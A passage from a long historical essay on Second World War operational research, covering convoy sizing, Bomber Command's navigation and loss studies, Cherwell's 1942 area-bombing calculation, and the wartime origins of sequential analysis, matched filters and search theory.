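The same ships could thus sail in fewer convoys, each at least as well protected. In the six months from August 1942, 94 convoys with 3,647 ships crossed the North Atlantic, and U-boats sank 117 of the ships (3.2 per cent). Had the same ships sailed in half as many convoys, with each convoy losing the same number as before, U-boats would have sunk 58 or 59 (1.6 per cent). If the larger convoys had been easier to sight, as the Americans assumed, the loss would have been about 2 per cent. Neither estimate includes the benefit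 of the denser screen.

That would have meant convoys of nearly 80 ships, which the Admiralty did not allow. But if it had filled every convoy to its own limit of 60, it would have needed only 61 convoys. By the same calculation, this would have saved 30 to 40 ships in those six months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that ports could have assembled and unloaded such convoys on time.

### The argument and the change

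McCue writes that before Blackett recommended the change, he also asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children in if they had to cross the Atlantic, and he chose a large one. McCue adds that another analyst worked out the argument about area and perimeter only afterwards. Blackett's group may have found from the records that the density of the screen mattered before anyone explained why large convoys had denser screens.

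The Admiralty accepted the advice after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument" and issued new orders in spring 1943. The Admiralty had good reasons to hesitate. Merchant ships kept radio silence and relayed visual signals, which became harder as the convoy grew, and large convoys were clumsy to turn. People also feared that more ships would fall behind, where U-boats could sink them, and that these losses would not appear in the convoy figures. The Americans found that this effect was small, because most stragglers had engine trouble or similar failures.

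The most serious objection to large convoys was delay in port. Suppose that a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90, because it waits longer for a convoy to form and for a berth to unload. Each voyage then takes 30 days instead of 25, so the same fleet carries a sixth less cargo. Safer crossings make up for that only gradually, as ships that would have sunk go on making voyages.

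The Americans calculated that ships in US coastal convoys carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried alone. But they assumed that U-boats would sink 20 per cent of lone ships in a month at sea, compared with 4 per cent of ships in convoy. On these assumptions, the convoyed fleet would be carrying more each month after about three months, and would have carried more in total after six or seven. Waters (2023), who had worked on the Naval Staff's history of the campaign, wrote in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* that the Admiralty's operational staff did not understand this cumulative effect until early 1943. He blamed misleading statistics, which counted a ship as lost from a convoy even if it had already left its escort. He also found a mathematical study of convoy defence in the Admiralty's vaults, written by an engineer, Lieutenant Commander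 Appleyard. The Navy had printed it early in 1918 and then ignored it.

Larger convoys cannot have caused most of the dramatic reduction in losses that McCue says followed Blackett's advice. Roskill (1957), in *The War at Sea 1939-1945*, the British official history, records that U-boats sank 72 ships in convoy worldwide in March 1943, 25 in April and 26 in May. He also lists 22 convoys that sailed on or near the North Atlantic routes between 6 April and 19 May. They averaged 41 ships, barely more than the previous autumn's average of 39, and the largest had 56. Convoys of up to 100 ships came later, after the Germans had withdrawn most of their U-boats from the North Atlantic. By then the main benefit of large convoys was probably that they needed fewer escorts.

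### What an extra escort or aircraft was worth

Blackett's other work on convoys put numbers on their protection. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, reproduces part of a paper of February 1943 in which Blackett plotted the ships sunk by each U-boat in a pack against the number of escorts. The American figures for 1941 and 1942 make the same comparison:

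| Average number of escorts | Pack attacks | Ships sunk per U-boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 | 22 | 0.88 |
| 6.7 | 51 | 0.75 |
| 11.1 | 75 | 0.34 |

The Americans estimated from these figures that each extra escort reduced the number of ships sunk by about 0.075 per U-boat. Against a pack of six, one more escort would save nearly half a ship per attack on average. The true value was probably higher, because the Navy usually sent more escorts where it expected the most danger, and the table leaves out attacks that escorts prevented.

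A straight line through the figures implies that 16 escorts would stop all losses. The analysts doubted this, though they thought that so many warships might deter U-boat commanders from attacking at all. Lloyd's computer model of two convoy battles suggests that the estimates also depended on the tactics the Germans were using at the time. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered them to attack individually, and Lloyd calculates that each would have sunk far more ships if a whole pack had fired together.

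The value of aircraft was easier to see, because the same convoys had air cover on some days and not on others. Between August and December 1942, U-boats in contact with North Atlantic convoys torpedoed 23 ships on 38 days with air cover, or 0.6 a day, and 75 ships on 43 days without it, or 1.75 a day. The packs were slightly smaller on days with cover, which accounts for a little of the difference. Air cover here meant four flights a day, each spending about two hours with the convoy. Weapons and Warfare says that eight hours of cover reduced losses by a third, but these figures show a reduction of about two-thirds. Roskill found that in the first five months of 1943 U-boats sank only two ships from Atlantic convoys while an anti-submarine air escort was present.

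Large convoys also made better use of aircraft, since the same flying hours covered more ships. The Americans worked through an example in which ten merchant ships and one escort become ready to sail each day, convoys spend six days in danger, and aircraft can provide a total of 12 hours of cover a day.

| | 30-ship convoys | 60-ship convoys | 90-ship convoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escorts per convoy | 3 | 6 | 9 |
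| Hours of air cover per convoy per day | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Relative losses from size alone | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Relative losses from escorts alone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Relative losses from air cover alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Relative losses overall | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The analysts multiplied the three effects to get the overall figures, so an error in any one carries through to the result. The air-cover figures come from curves that they sketched largely from general reasoning and checked against a single observed point. In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, the volume they edited from this work, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) warned that new weapons and tactics soon made most conclusions about the U-boat war out of date.

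Blackett told the Cabinet committee that one Liberator would save about 16 ships over its working life. According to the daily figures, four flights a day prevented about 1.15 sinkings, or 0.29 per flight, so saving 16 ships would take about 55 flights. Each flight would have to reach a convoy that U-boats had already found, and commanders did not always know which convoys those were.

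## Bomber Command: operational research under a contested policy

The Liberators that Blackett wanted for the convoys would otherwise have gone to bomb Germany, and in 1941 nobody knew how much that bombing achieved. Bomber Command flew mostly at night, because German fighters had destroyed half the aircraft in each of two daylight formations over the North Sea in December 1939. Its crews usually reported finding their targets, but daylight photographs showed that some oil plants they claimed to have put out of action were still working.

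Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged for D. M. Butt, an official in the War Cabinet secretariat, to check the accuracy of night bombing. In August 1941 Butt studied more than 600 photographs that the bombers had taken in June and July. He counted an aircraft as having reached its target if it came within five miles, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 80 square miles.

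| Aircraft whose crews reported an attack | Share within five miles of the target |
| --- | --- |
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

Of every 100 aircraft sent, about 67 reported attacking and about 22 came within five miles of the target. Butt's overall result was therefore that a third of the attacking aircraft came that close. The Air Ministry gives this result as a quarter, which matches his figure for Germany alone.

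Senior officers at Bomber Command objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders tended to give the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over the command in February 1942, later said that the cameras had gone to the best crews. Nearly half the photographs were not taken when the bombs were released, though Butt could still compare them with where the navigator thought he was. These flaws could have shifted the figures, but they are unlikely to explain nine misses out of ten over the Ruhr. Churchill called Butt's report "a very serious paper" and asked the Chief of the Air Staff for proposals.

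In the same month, Harris's predecessor, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for an operational research section like Coastal Command's. He wanted it to find out how to put more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost, and it started work on 18 September. Butt's findings made the need obvious, but Basil Dickins, a civil servant from the Ministry of Aircraft Production, had been writing monthly reports on bomber losses since August 1940. He became the section's head.

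### Finding the target

Most navigators relied on dead reckoning, which means calculating the aircraft's position from its speed, heading, time flown and the forecast wind. If the forecast is wrong by 20 miles an hour, after three hours the aircraft is 60 miles from its calculated position. A navigator can correct the error by getting a fix, a position found from a landmark, the stars or a radio bearing. The section examined the logs of 178 sorties from 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of them the navigator had not obtained a fix. Among aircraft that reached the target area, those on dead reckoning alone searched for the target for an average of 19 minutes, compared with eight minutes for those with three or four fixes.

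Gee, a radio navigation aid from TRE, the main British radar laboratory, came into use in March 1942. Two ground stations sent out pulses together, and the difference between their arrival times placed the aircraft on a known line. A second pair of stations gave another line, and the aircraft was where the lines crossed. The section compared the share of aircraft sent out that attacked the target area in the seven months before Gee and the five months after. On raids against France and the Low Countries, the share rose from 42 to 63 per cent. On German coastal towns, mostly beyond Gee's range, it rose from 33 to 44 per cent, because crews could navigate accurately for part of the way. The later months had shorter nights and better weather, but results improved in all conditions, and the gain was largest when the weather was moderate or poor.

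The section's most valuable idea was a new use for Oboe, a much more accurate aid in which two ground stations tracked an aircraft and signalled when to release its bombs. TRE had designed it for precision bombing, but a pair of stations could handle only one aircraft at a time, so it seemed useful only against small targets such as battleships. Dickins suggested that a few Oboe aircraft drop coloured markers for all the others to aim at. G. A. Roberts of the section worked out the details and organised the calibration. The trial bombing in France was so accurate that it exposed errors in how the British and French maps fitted together.

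From March 1943 the command used this method in heavy attacks on Essen and the rest of the Ruhr. The section estimated that Oboe raids in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by the Pathfinder Force, the squadrons that marked targets for the other bombers. Its assessment of those earlier raids was less convincing. It reported that Pathfinders had raised the share of aircraft reaching the target from an expected 25 per cent to 41 per cent, but that figure covered only the nine of 26 raids that had gone better than expected, so it was bound to show an improvement.

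By the end of 1944, with Gee stations on the Continent, about 95 per cent of bombs aimed at distant German targets fell within three miles of them. The section deserves only part of the credit. TRE built the equipment, and the Allied advance through France had weakened the German defences. The squadrons developed one of the best methods, in which a "master bomber" circled low over the target and corrected the others by radio.

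### The bomber stream

The section also changed how the bombers travelled. In 1941 each crew chose its own route and time, so aircraft crossed the German defences singly or in pairs. Ground controllers used radar to guide night fighters to them. If a controller needed ten minutes for each interception, he could attempt 30 while 100 bombers crossed his area over five hours, but only three if they all crossed in half an hour.

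Bomber Command's Operational Research Section compared losses on similar raids in similar weather and found that concentrating the bombers reduced losses in practice. It recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour reach the target on dark nights and at least 80 under a high moon. Headquarters ordered these densities with some trepidation, and by the end of the war the command was achieving densities ten times as high.

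Crews worried about colliding in the dark. Before the raid on Cologne by about 1,000 bombers in May 1942, the commander-in-chief wanted an immediate estimate of the danger. The section had no record of any collision on earlier raids. It reasoned that collisions increase with the square of the density, because there are more aircraft and each has more neighbours. To illustrate with invented figures, if 100 hours of raiding at 100 aircraft an hour had produced no collision, the rate would probably be below one in 100 hours. At 1,000 aircraft an hour, it would then be below about one an hour. The section's actual estimate was "not more than one per hour", and the raid lost one aircraft to collision.

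Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, joined the section in July 1943 at the age of 19, after two years at Cambridge. According to his *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), Reuben Smeed, who led the work on losses, asked him that year to collect evidence that would persuade crews to stay in the stream. Dyson found seven cases of heavy bombers that had collided over Germany and come home. In training flights over England, there were about three fatal collisions for each one that the aircraft survived, so he assumed 21 fatal collisions over Germany, or 42 aircraft lost. Over about 60,000 sorties, that was a loss rate of 0.07 per cent.

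The section's later reports put the loss from collisions higher, at up to 0.25 per cent of sorties, but both figures were far below the usual total loss of about 5 per cent. Harris ordered the bombers to fly closer together. Many crews still strayed, because they often had near misses with other bombers and almost never saw a fighter.

In July 1943 the bombers began dropping Window, strips of metallised paper that filled German radar screens with false echoes. On the first night only 12 of 791 bombers failed to return. Within a month losses were back to about 5 per cent, as the Germans sent their fighters into the stream to look for their own targets. A fighter that found a dense stream could now find many bombers. The section still argued for density, since dispersed bombers would again be easy targets for ground-controlled fighters, but it also recommended splitting the force between several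 targets.

Headquarters waited to change tactics until it was satisfied that the old ones had failed. In March 1944 it sent large forces along predictable routes to Berlin, losing 72 of 791 aircraft, and to Nuremberg, losing 94 of 795. On other nights the new tactics reduced losses. The Air Ministry concedes that the operational research section could have found the cause of the rising losses sooner if it had plotted German fighter movements on its raid maps.

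### Did experience help crews survive?

A crew had to complete 30 operations before it could rest. At a loss rate of 4.5 per cent per operation, the chance of completing all 30 is 0.955³⁰, or about 25 per cent, the figure Dyson gives. Officers encouraged crews by telling them that the danger fell after the first few operations.

Dyson tested this with a method that he had developed for Monica, a tail radar that warned of aircraft approaching from behind. He could not simply compare bombers with and without it. More Halifaxes than Lancasters carried Monica, and Halifaxes usually had higher losses anyway. An invented pair of raids shows the problem:

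| | With Monica | Lost | Without Monica | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Halifaxes | 60 | 7 | 40 | 3 |
| 200 Lancasters | 40 | 2 | 160 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 200 | 11 |

The data give no sign that Monica had any effect, although 9 per cent of the aircraft carrying it were lost, against 5.5 per cent of those without it. Ten of the 100 Halifaxes were lost, so if Monica made no difference, six of the 60 that carried it should have been lost. Seven were. Two of the Lancasters with Monica should have been lost, and two were. The total excess is one aircraft, and chance alone would commonly produce an excess or shortfall of about two.

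Dyson added up the differences in this way over many real operations and found that Monica was useless. Crews were already switching it off because of its false alarms. Dyson then compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference to losses.

The Air Ministry, by contrast, reports that inexperienced pilots were more likely to be lost. After heavy Halifax losses in autumn 1942, the section found that missing pilots who had first made fewer than three flights as second pilot or on easy targets had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those who had made six had lasted about eight. The command then gave all new Halifax pilots more preparation. Later reports for two of its groups again named inexperience as the main cause of losses.

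The Halifax study is weaker evidence than it looks because it covered only missing pilots, and the number of operations a missing pilot had flown depends on how recently he had started as well as on how dangerous each flight was. Dyson's method avoids this problem, but he was writing from memory six decades later and gives no figures. Both findings may be partly right, since a pilot could learn a lot that helped him survive on his first few flights and little afterwards. The extra preparation may also have removed the difference by the time Dyson looked for it.

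### Guns, hatches and an undetected weapon

Dyson believed experience did not help because crews never saw what was killing them. Many German fighters carried guns that fired upwards at 60 degrees, so a pilot could fly underneath a bomber and shoot at it without being seen. Smeed interviewed airmen who had survived being shot down and made their way home. Most described a burst of fire with no warning, but the section did not guess the reason. Dyson said in an interview that the section discovered these guns only after the war. Its detailed survey of battle damage was also unlikely to reveal them, because it covered only the bombers that returned.

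Smeed and Dyson wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. They thought the lighter, smoother aircraft would fly 50 miles an hour faster. At 250 miles an hour instead of 200, a bomber would cross 600 miles of defended territory in 2.4 hours instead of 3. Even if the same number of bombers were lost, each would have carried two fewer men. Dyson adds, in a passage in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, that losses depended mainly on whether German controllers got their fighters into the bomber stream before it reached the target, so the extra speed might have made an enormous difference.

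According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press this on Harris. Nobody tested the proposal, so Dyson's claim that it might have saved thousands of men is a guess. Fighters might also have attacked more boldly if they had known the bombers were unarmed. According to the Air Ministry, the section gave more modest advice about guns. It found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99 per cent of combats and suggested carrying 3,000 rather than up to 10,000. It also warned that one group's policy of firing first had led to more attacks by fighters and more bombers hit by other bombers.

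The section's findings on escape were more definite. Of the men in missing Lancasters, 11 per cent survived as prisoners, compared with 17 per cent for Stirlings and 29 per cent for Halifaxes. If Lancaster crews of seven had got out as often as Halifax crews, about 1,250 more men would have lived for every 1,000 Lancasters lost. The section blamed the narrow fuselage and a poor rear hatch, though it also thought the Lancaster might be more likely to break up in the air. It suggested considering a new hatch in the rear floor and redesigning the others so that they would not jam. Mike O'Loughlin, who shared Dyson's office, spent about two years trying to get the Lancaster's hatch enlarged, and by the time he succeeded the war was almost over.

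Recommendations could also stall when the evidence was strong and the command was willing. The section showed that bombers often caught fire because a bullet ignited the vapour in a half-empty fuel tank, and it recommended filling the empty space with nitrogen. In a test, two tanks each exploded after one incendiary round. Bomber Command demanded nitrogen for all its four-engined aircraft in April 1943. The first aircraft equipped with it flew a year later and had defects, and the command made little further progress before the war ended.

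### Cherwell's calculation

All of this work took the purpose of the bombing as settled, but in 1942 the government was still arguing about it. Butt had shown that most crews could not find a factory at night. The Air Staff's answer was to attack whole towns, which were easier to find, in the hope of breaking the morale of the people who lived there. The Navy wanted some of the bombers for the war at sea. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a short calculation in support of bombing towns. According to the text in time.graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, it began with the effects of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns:

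1. One ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A new bomber will fly about 14 operations with about three tons each time, so it will drop about 40 tons before it is lost.
3. Each bomber can therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. Over 22 million Germans live in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people.

Cherwell expected factories to deliver about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. He assumed that they would drop 400,000 tons of bombs and that half would land on the built-up areas of the 58 towns. If each of those 200,000 tons made 100 to 200 people homeless, the total would be 20 to 40 million, roughly the towns' entire population or more. He argued that losing a home damaged morale more than losing friends or relatives, and that Hull had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of its houses.

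Some of the steps are doubtful. Bombs that land on ruins make nobody homeless, so the effect per ton falls as the destruction spreads. If enough bombs to make 30 million people homeless without overlap fell at random among 22 million, about 74 per cent (1 − e^(−30/22)) would lose their homes, which would still have been a catastrophe. The assumption that half the bombs would hit was a more serious problem. At Butt's rate of 22 aircraft in 100, only 88,000 tons would fall within five miles of the target, and much of that would land in fields. Cherwell was relying on Gee and later aids to make crews far more accurate than those in the survey he had commissioned.

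The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, found the calculation "simple, clear and convincing", though he set conditions about bomber production (Sinclair, 1942, *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*). Sir Henry Tizard did not reject bombing towns in principle, but he doubted that the policy could be decisive before mid-1943 (Tizard, 1942, *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*). He told Sinclair that it could succeed only on a much larger scale (Tizard, 1942, *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*). Cherwell replied to Tizard that even on his low figures the effect on Germany would be catastrophic (Cherwell, 1942, *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*).

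The novelist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures in 1960. In his account, Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, Blackett independently thought it was six times too high, and the postwar survey found it was ten times too high. Snow describes the minute inaccurately, however. A passage of his quoted on justquotes gives the aim as destroying half the houses in towns of more than 50,000 people, whereas the minute dealt with people made homeless in towns of more than 100,000.

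The government asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, what bombing could achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. His report of 20 May gave no answer, because he could not even decide how much the German raids had reduced British war production or morale, and so had no basis for predicting the effect on Germany. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, scientists at the Ministry of Home Security, had led the survey of Hull and Birmingham from which Cherwell took his figures. In their full report, issued after Cherwell's minute, they found no evidence of panic in either town. Ten days after Singleton reported, the 1,000-bomber raid destroyed much of central Cologne and did more than any calculation to secure the bomber force.

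After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless. That was equal to about a third of the people who had lived in Cherwell's 58 towns, and it took two more years of bombing than he had allowed for. The survey also found that morale had fallen but that people kept working as long as they had the means. Cherwell was therefore wrong about the numbers, which his critics had concentrated on in 1942, and about what people would do after losing their homes.

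### A section that did not study the policy

Bomber Command's operational research section studied whether bombs hit the target and how many aircraft came back. The Air Ministry says that the section "did not attempt studies concerned with the policy of attacking particular target systems". Another group of scientists, under the Ministry of Home Security, estimated what the bombing did to Germany, and the Air Ministry's Directorate of Bomber Operations supervised them.

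Coastal Command's scientists and officers agreed on their aim, and they could eventually count the U-boats sunk. Bomber Command's accuracy was a proxy measure, useful only if destroying city centres would bring Germany closer to defeat. Its operational research section could raise the share of bombs falling within three miles of the target to 95 per cent without learning whether that was true.

Even the damage could be hard to see. Harris attacked Berlin 16 times between November 1943 and March 1944, and for weeks cloud prevented reconnaissance aircraft from photographing the city. Dyson (1979) recalled in *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians* that officers told the crews they were winning. The command lost 492 bombers, while industrial production in Berlin kept rising.

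Dyson blames the section's weakness on Dickins, who gave Harris "information rather than advice". Blackett could threaten to resign and return to a university, and as a former naval officer he had the admirals' respect. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on Harris. In the interview *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson said the command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did. Secrecy weakened the section further. It had a punched card for every sortie, but according to a summary of another interview with Dyson, *Prewar Life and Political Views*, it withheld its findings from the airmen in case the Germans captured and questioned them.

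Dyson was a junior member of the section and was not present when Dickins spoke to Harris. The Air Ministry's history, drawn from the sections' own accounts, tends to support the opposite view. Formally, Dickins had most of what Blackett's rules required, since he worked at headquarters, had access to the records of past operations and could see the commander-in-chief at any time. Harris also took unwelcome advice from him, telling crews to stop weaving over heavily defended targets and keeping the bombers in a dense stream when others doubted it. After the war Harris wrote that without the section, many problems would have been solved only by costly trial and error.

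The section probably saved many aircrew, and its work on Oboe helped the command hit railways and gun batteries accurately before the Normandy landings. Dyson, in *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, thought it did a good job "as far as circumstances allowed". Its success also made area bombing more destructive, which counts in its favour only for those who accept the policy.

A more independent head than Dickins might have won the argument over turrets or escape hatches, where Harris could have given way without abandoning his beliefs. He would have been much less likely to change the strategy. Harris had staked his career on the belief that bombing could win the war, and the government had built the force for that purpose. Tizard and Blackett, who had the standing Dickins lacked, challenged Cherwell's figures in 1942, but the bombing of towns went ahead.

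## Theory that came out of the wartime programmes

Bomber Command's survey of battle damage covered only the aircraft that came home. In New York, Abraham Wald, a mathematician who had fled Vienna in 1938, found a way to use such incomplete data. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes W. Allen Wallis, who directed Wald's group, on how the problem arose. The military was inclined to protect the parts of an aircraft with the most hits. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over the whole aircraft, so a part with fewer holes than expected for its size was probably one where a hit was fatal.

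Suppose 100 aircraft each take one hit, 20 of them in the engines. Of those 20, 10 crash, as do 2 of the other 80. The 88 that return have 10 engine hits, or 11 per cent, although the engines took 20 per cent of all hits. Someone who counted only the holes in returning aircraft would therefore armour other parts instead of the engines. Wald's memoranda on this problem were not published until 1980, but work on another practical question put to his group became a branch of statistics within a few years.

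### Stopping a test early

Wald's group was the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which the NDRC funded through its Applied Mathematics Panel. The panel's head, Warren Weaver, had it set up in 1942 to simplify a British theory of air combat. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the group first used the theory to ask whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre guns or four 20 mm guns. It tried five assumptions about how vulnerable the aircraft were. Four favoured the .50-calibre guns and one favoured the 20 mm guns, so the answer depended on the aircraft's actual vulnerability, which nobody had measured.

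Garret Schuyler, a captain in the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, raised the question that led to a general theory. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces the account of Friedman, then a young economist in the group. To compare two designs of shell, the Navy fired them in pairs and recorded which did better each time. The standard method was to fire a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, and call one design superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them. Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was hopeless, so firing the rest wasted ammunition. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin et al., 2020) describes his problem as measuring hits by anti-aircraft fire on a dive bomber, but the complaint was the same.

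He was right about the waste, but stopping whenever the results look convincing can mislead, because one of two equally good designs will sometimes be ahead by luck. If a tester allows a 5 per cent chance of error at each look, checks the results ten times and stops at the first apparent difference, he will wrongly conclude that one of two equal designs is better about 19 per cent of the time.

Wallis and Friedman saw that a test designed to stop early might do better than the standard one, and on a walk home they discussed whether to develop the idea themselves. Friedman thought they might never have a bigger idea, and they knew they could expect little credit if they gave it away. But they doubted their mathematical ability, so they decided to give it to Wald. They needed permission to approach him, because the group considered his time "too valuable to be wasted". Wald was unimpressed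 at their first meeting. A day later he thought such tests might exist but would be less powerful than the standard ones. On the second day he telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

Wald's rule compares two hypotheses after every observation. Suppose an inspector wants to accept batches of fuses in which 10 per cent are defective, reject batches in which 30 per cent are, and be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time in either case. A defective fuse is three times as likely in a bad batch as in a good one (0.3 ÷ 0.1). A working fuse is 0.78 times as likely (0.7 ÷ 0.9). The inspector multiplies these ratios together as the results come in, or adds their logarithms, which is easier:

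- each defective fuse adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099
- each working fuse subtracts 0.251, because ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.251

The inspector rejects the batch when the total reaches +2.94, accepts it when the total reaches −2.94, and otherwise tests another fuse. The number 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05. Any run of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one. If the inspector rejects 95 per cent of bad batches, he therefore rejects at most 5 per cent of good ones.

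An inspector who dislikes logarithms can work from a table prepared in advance:

| Fuses tested | Accept if defectives are at most | Reject if defectives are at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | (too early) | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 |

The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average change per fuse. In a good batch, each fuse changes the total by 0.1 × 1.099 − 0.9 × 0.251 = −0.116 on average. The total ends at −2.94 in 95 per cent of tests and at +2.94 in 5 per cent, an average of −2.65, so the test takes about 2.65 ÷ 0.116 = 23 fuses. In a bad batch, the average change is +0.154 and the test takes about 17 fuses. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 39 by the usual approximation. The true sequential averages are slightly higher than 23 and 17 because the last fuse usually carries the total a little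 past the limit.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, when one of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The saving is smaller when the true defect rate lies between the two hypothesised rates. If 19 per cent of the fuses are defective, the total drifts in neither direction and the test takes about 31 observations on average. Some tests run well past 39, which makes it hard to schedule a firing range.

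The NDRC thought sequential analysis valuable enough to keep from the enemy. Wald (1945) explained it publicly in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, presenting it as a general procedure in which the investigator chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept. Wojton and colleagues trace the idea to Dodge and Romig, who proposed in 1929 that inspectors take a second sample only when the first gave an unclear answer. Siegmund writes in *Sequential Analysis* that the modern theory arose simultaneously in the United States and Britain, in both cases from the need to inspect war supplies more efficiently.

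Medical researchers now often use sequential methods, partly because stopping a trial early can spare patients an inferior treatment. The American military, which asked the original question, uses them much less. Wojton and colleagues explain that its test plans usually fix the number of runs, and the resources for them, long before there are any results.

### Finding an echo in noise

Radar designers wanted to know how weak an echo a receiver could detect. The power of an echo falls to a sixteenth when the range doubles, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back. The random motion of electrons in the receiver's circuits also produces noise. A designer can filter out some of this noise by letting through only a narrow band of frequencies, but too narrow a band also weakens the echo.

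Dwight North, of RCA Laboratories in Princeton, worked out the best filter in a classified report of June 1943. Suppose an echo has strengths 3, 2 and 1 at three successive moments, and the receiver adds independent random noise of typical size 1 to each reading. The filter multiplies the three readings by weights and adds them up. The squares of independent noise add, so weights of 3, 2 and 1 give a typical total noise of √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.74.

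| Weights | Echo | Noise | Echo ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 3.74 | 2.67 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 14 | 3.74 | 3.74 |

The best weights are proportional to the echo itself. The noise is equally large at every moment, so a reading taken when the echo is strong is more informative than one taken when it is weak, and a reading taken when there is no echo adds only noise. In general, if the echo has strengths *s*ᵢ, the weights are *w*ᵢ and the noise has typical size σ, the ratio is

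Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ (σ√Σ*w*ᵢ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √(Σ*s*ᵢ²) ÷ σ, and it reaches that value only when the weights have the same shape as the echo.

An electrical filter weights each part of a signal by how long ago it arrived. When the end of an echo arrives, the beginning has been in the filter longest, so the filter must give its oldest input the weight that suits the beginning. The filter's response to a brief impulse is therefore the radar pulse run backwards. Woodward, in *Theory of Radar Information*, credits this result to John Van Vleck and David Middleton, who had reached it independently at Harvard. They called the filter a matched filter.

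The best possible signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the sum of the squares of the signal strengths, which measures the pulse's energy. A long, weak pulse is therefore as easy to detect as a short, strong one of the same energy. Designers later used this fact in radars whose transmitters could not produce very high power.

For the simple rectangular pulses of wartime radar, the theory mainly showed that better filters could add little. A filter that simply passes a band of frequencies of the right width, about 1.4 million cycles a second for a one-microsecond pulse, achieves 82 per cent of the best possible ratio of echo power to noise power. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of range, a perfect filter would have increased the range by only about 5 per cent.

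Adding many echoes from the same target offered a much larger gain. With *n* pulses the echo grows *n* times and the noise only √*n* times, so 100 pulses improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. North (1963), in *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems*, noted that adding the echoes before the receiver converted them to a brightness or height on the screen was best in theory but very difficult in practice.

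The question came from the engineers who were building radars, and North could work on it in an industrial research laboratory without having to deliver a particular radar set. James Lawson, who had built the Radiation Laboratory's first single-aerial switch, and the theoretical physicist George Uhlenbeck treated the subject fully in *Threshold Signals* (1950), a volume of the Radiation Laboratory Series. They combined the theory of noise with experiments on what operators could see on a screen, and had time to write it up only after the war. North's own report was hard to obtain until a journal reprinted it in 1963. In *Preface to North paper*, Blake (1963) said that it was still of great value in current research.

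### Searching at random

Commanders used the operational sweep rate to judge how well past patrols had searched. Planners also needed to know how many hours to fly over an area to have a good chance of finding a submarine there. Bernard Koopman, a Columbia mathematician in Philip Morse's Navy group, worked out a general answer.

Suppose an aircraft flies at speed *v* for a time *T* over an area *A*, and sees everything within a strip of width *W* and nothing outside it. The submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and the aircraft's path is random. The derivation takes four steps:

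1. The path has length *vT*. Divide it into *n* equal pieces, each of which sweeps an area *WvT*/*n*.
2. The chance that the submarine lies in the strip swept by one piece is *WvT*/(*nA*), so the chance of missing it there is 1 − *WvT*/(*nA*).
3. If the pieces are independent, the chance of missing it on all of them is (1 − *WvT*/*nA*)ⁿ.
4. As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*WvT*/*A*), so the chance of finding the submarine is

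*P* = 1 − exp(−*WvT*/*A*)

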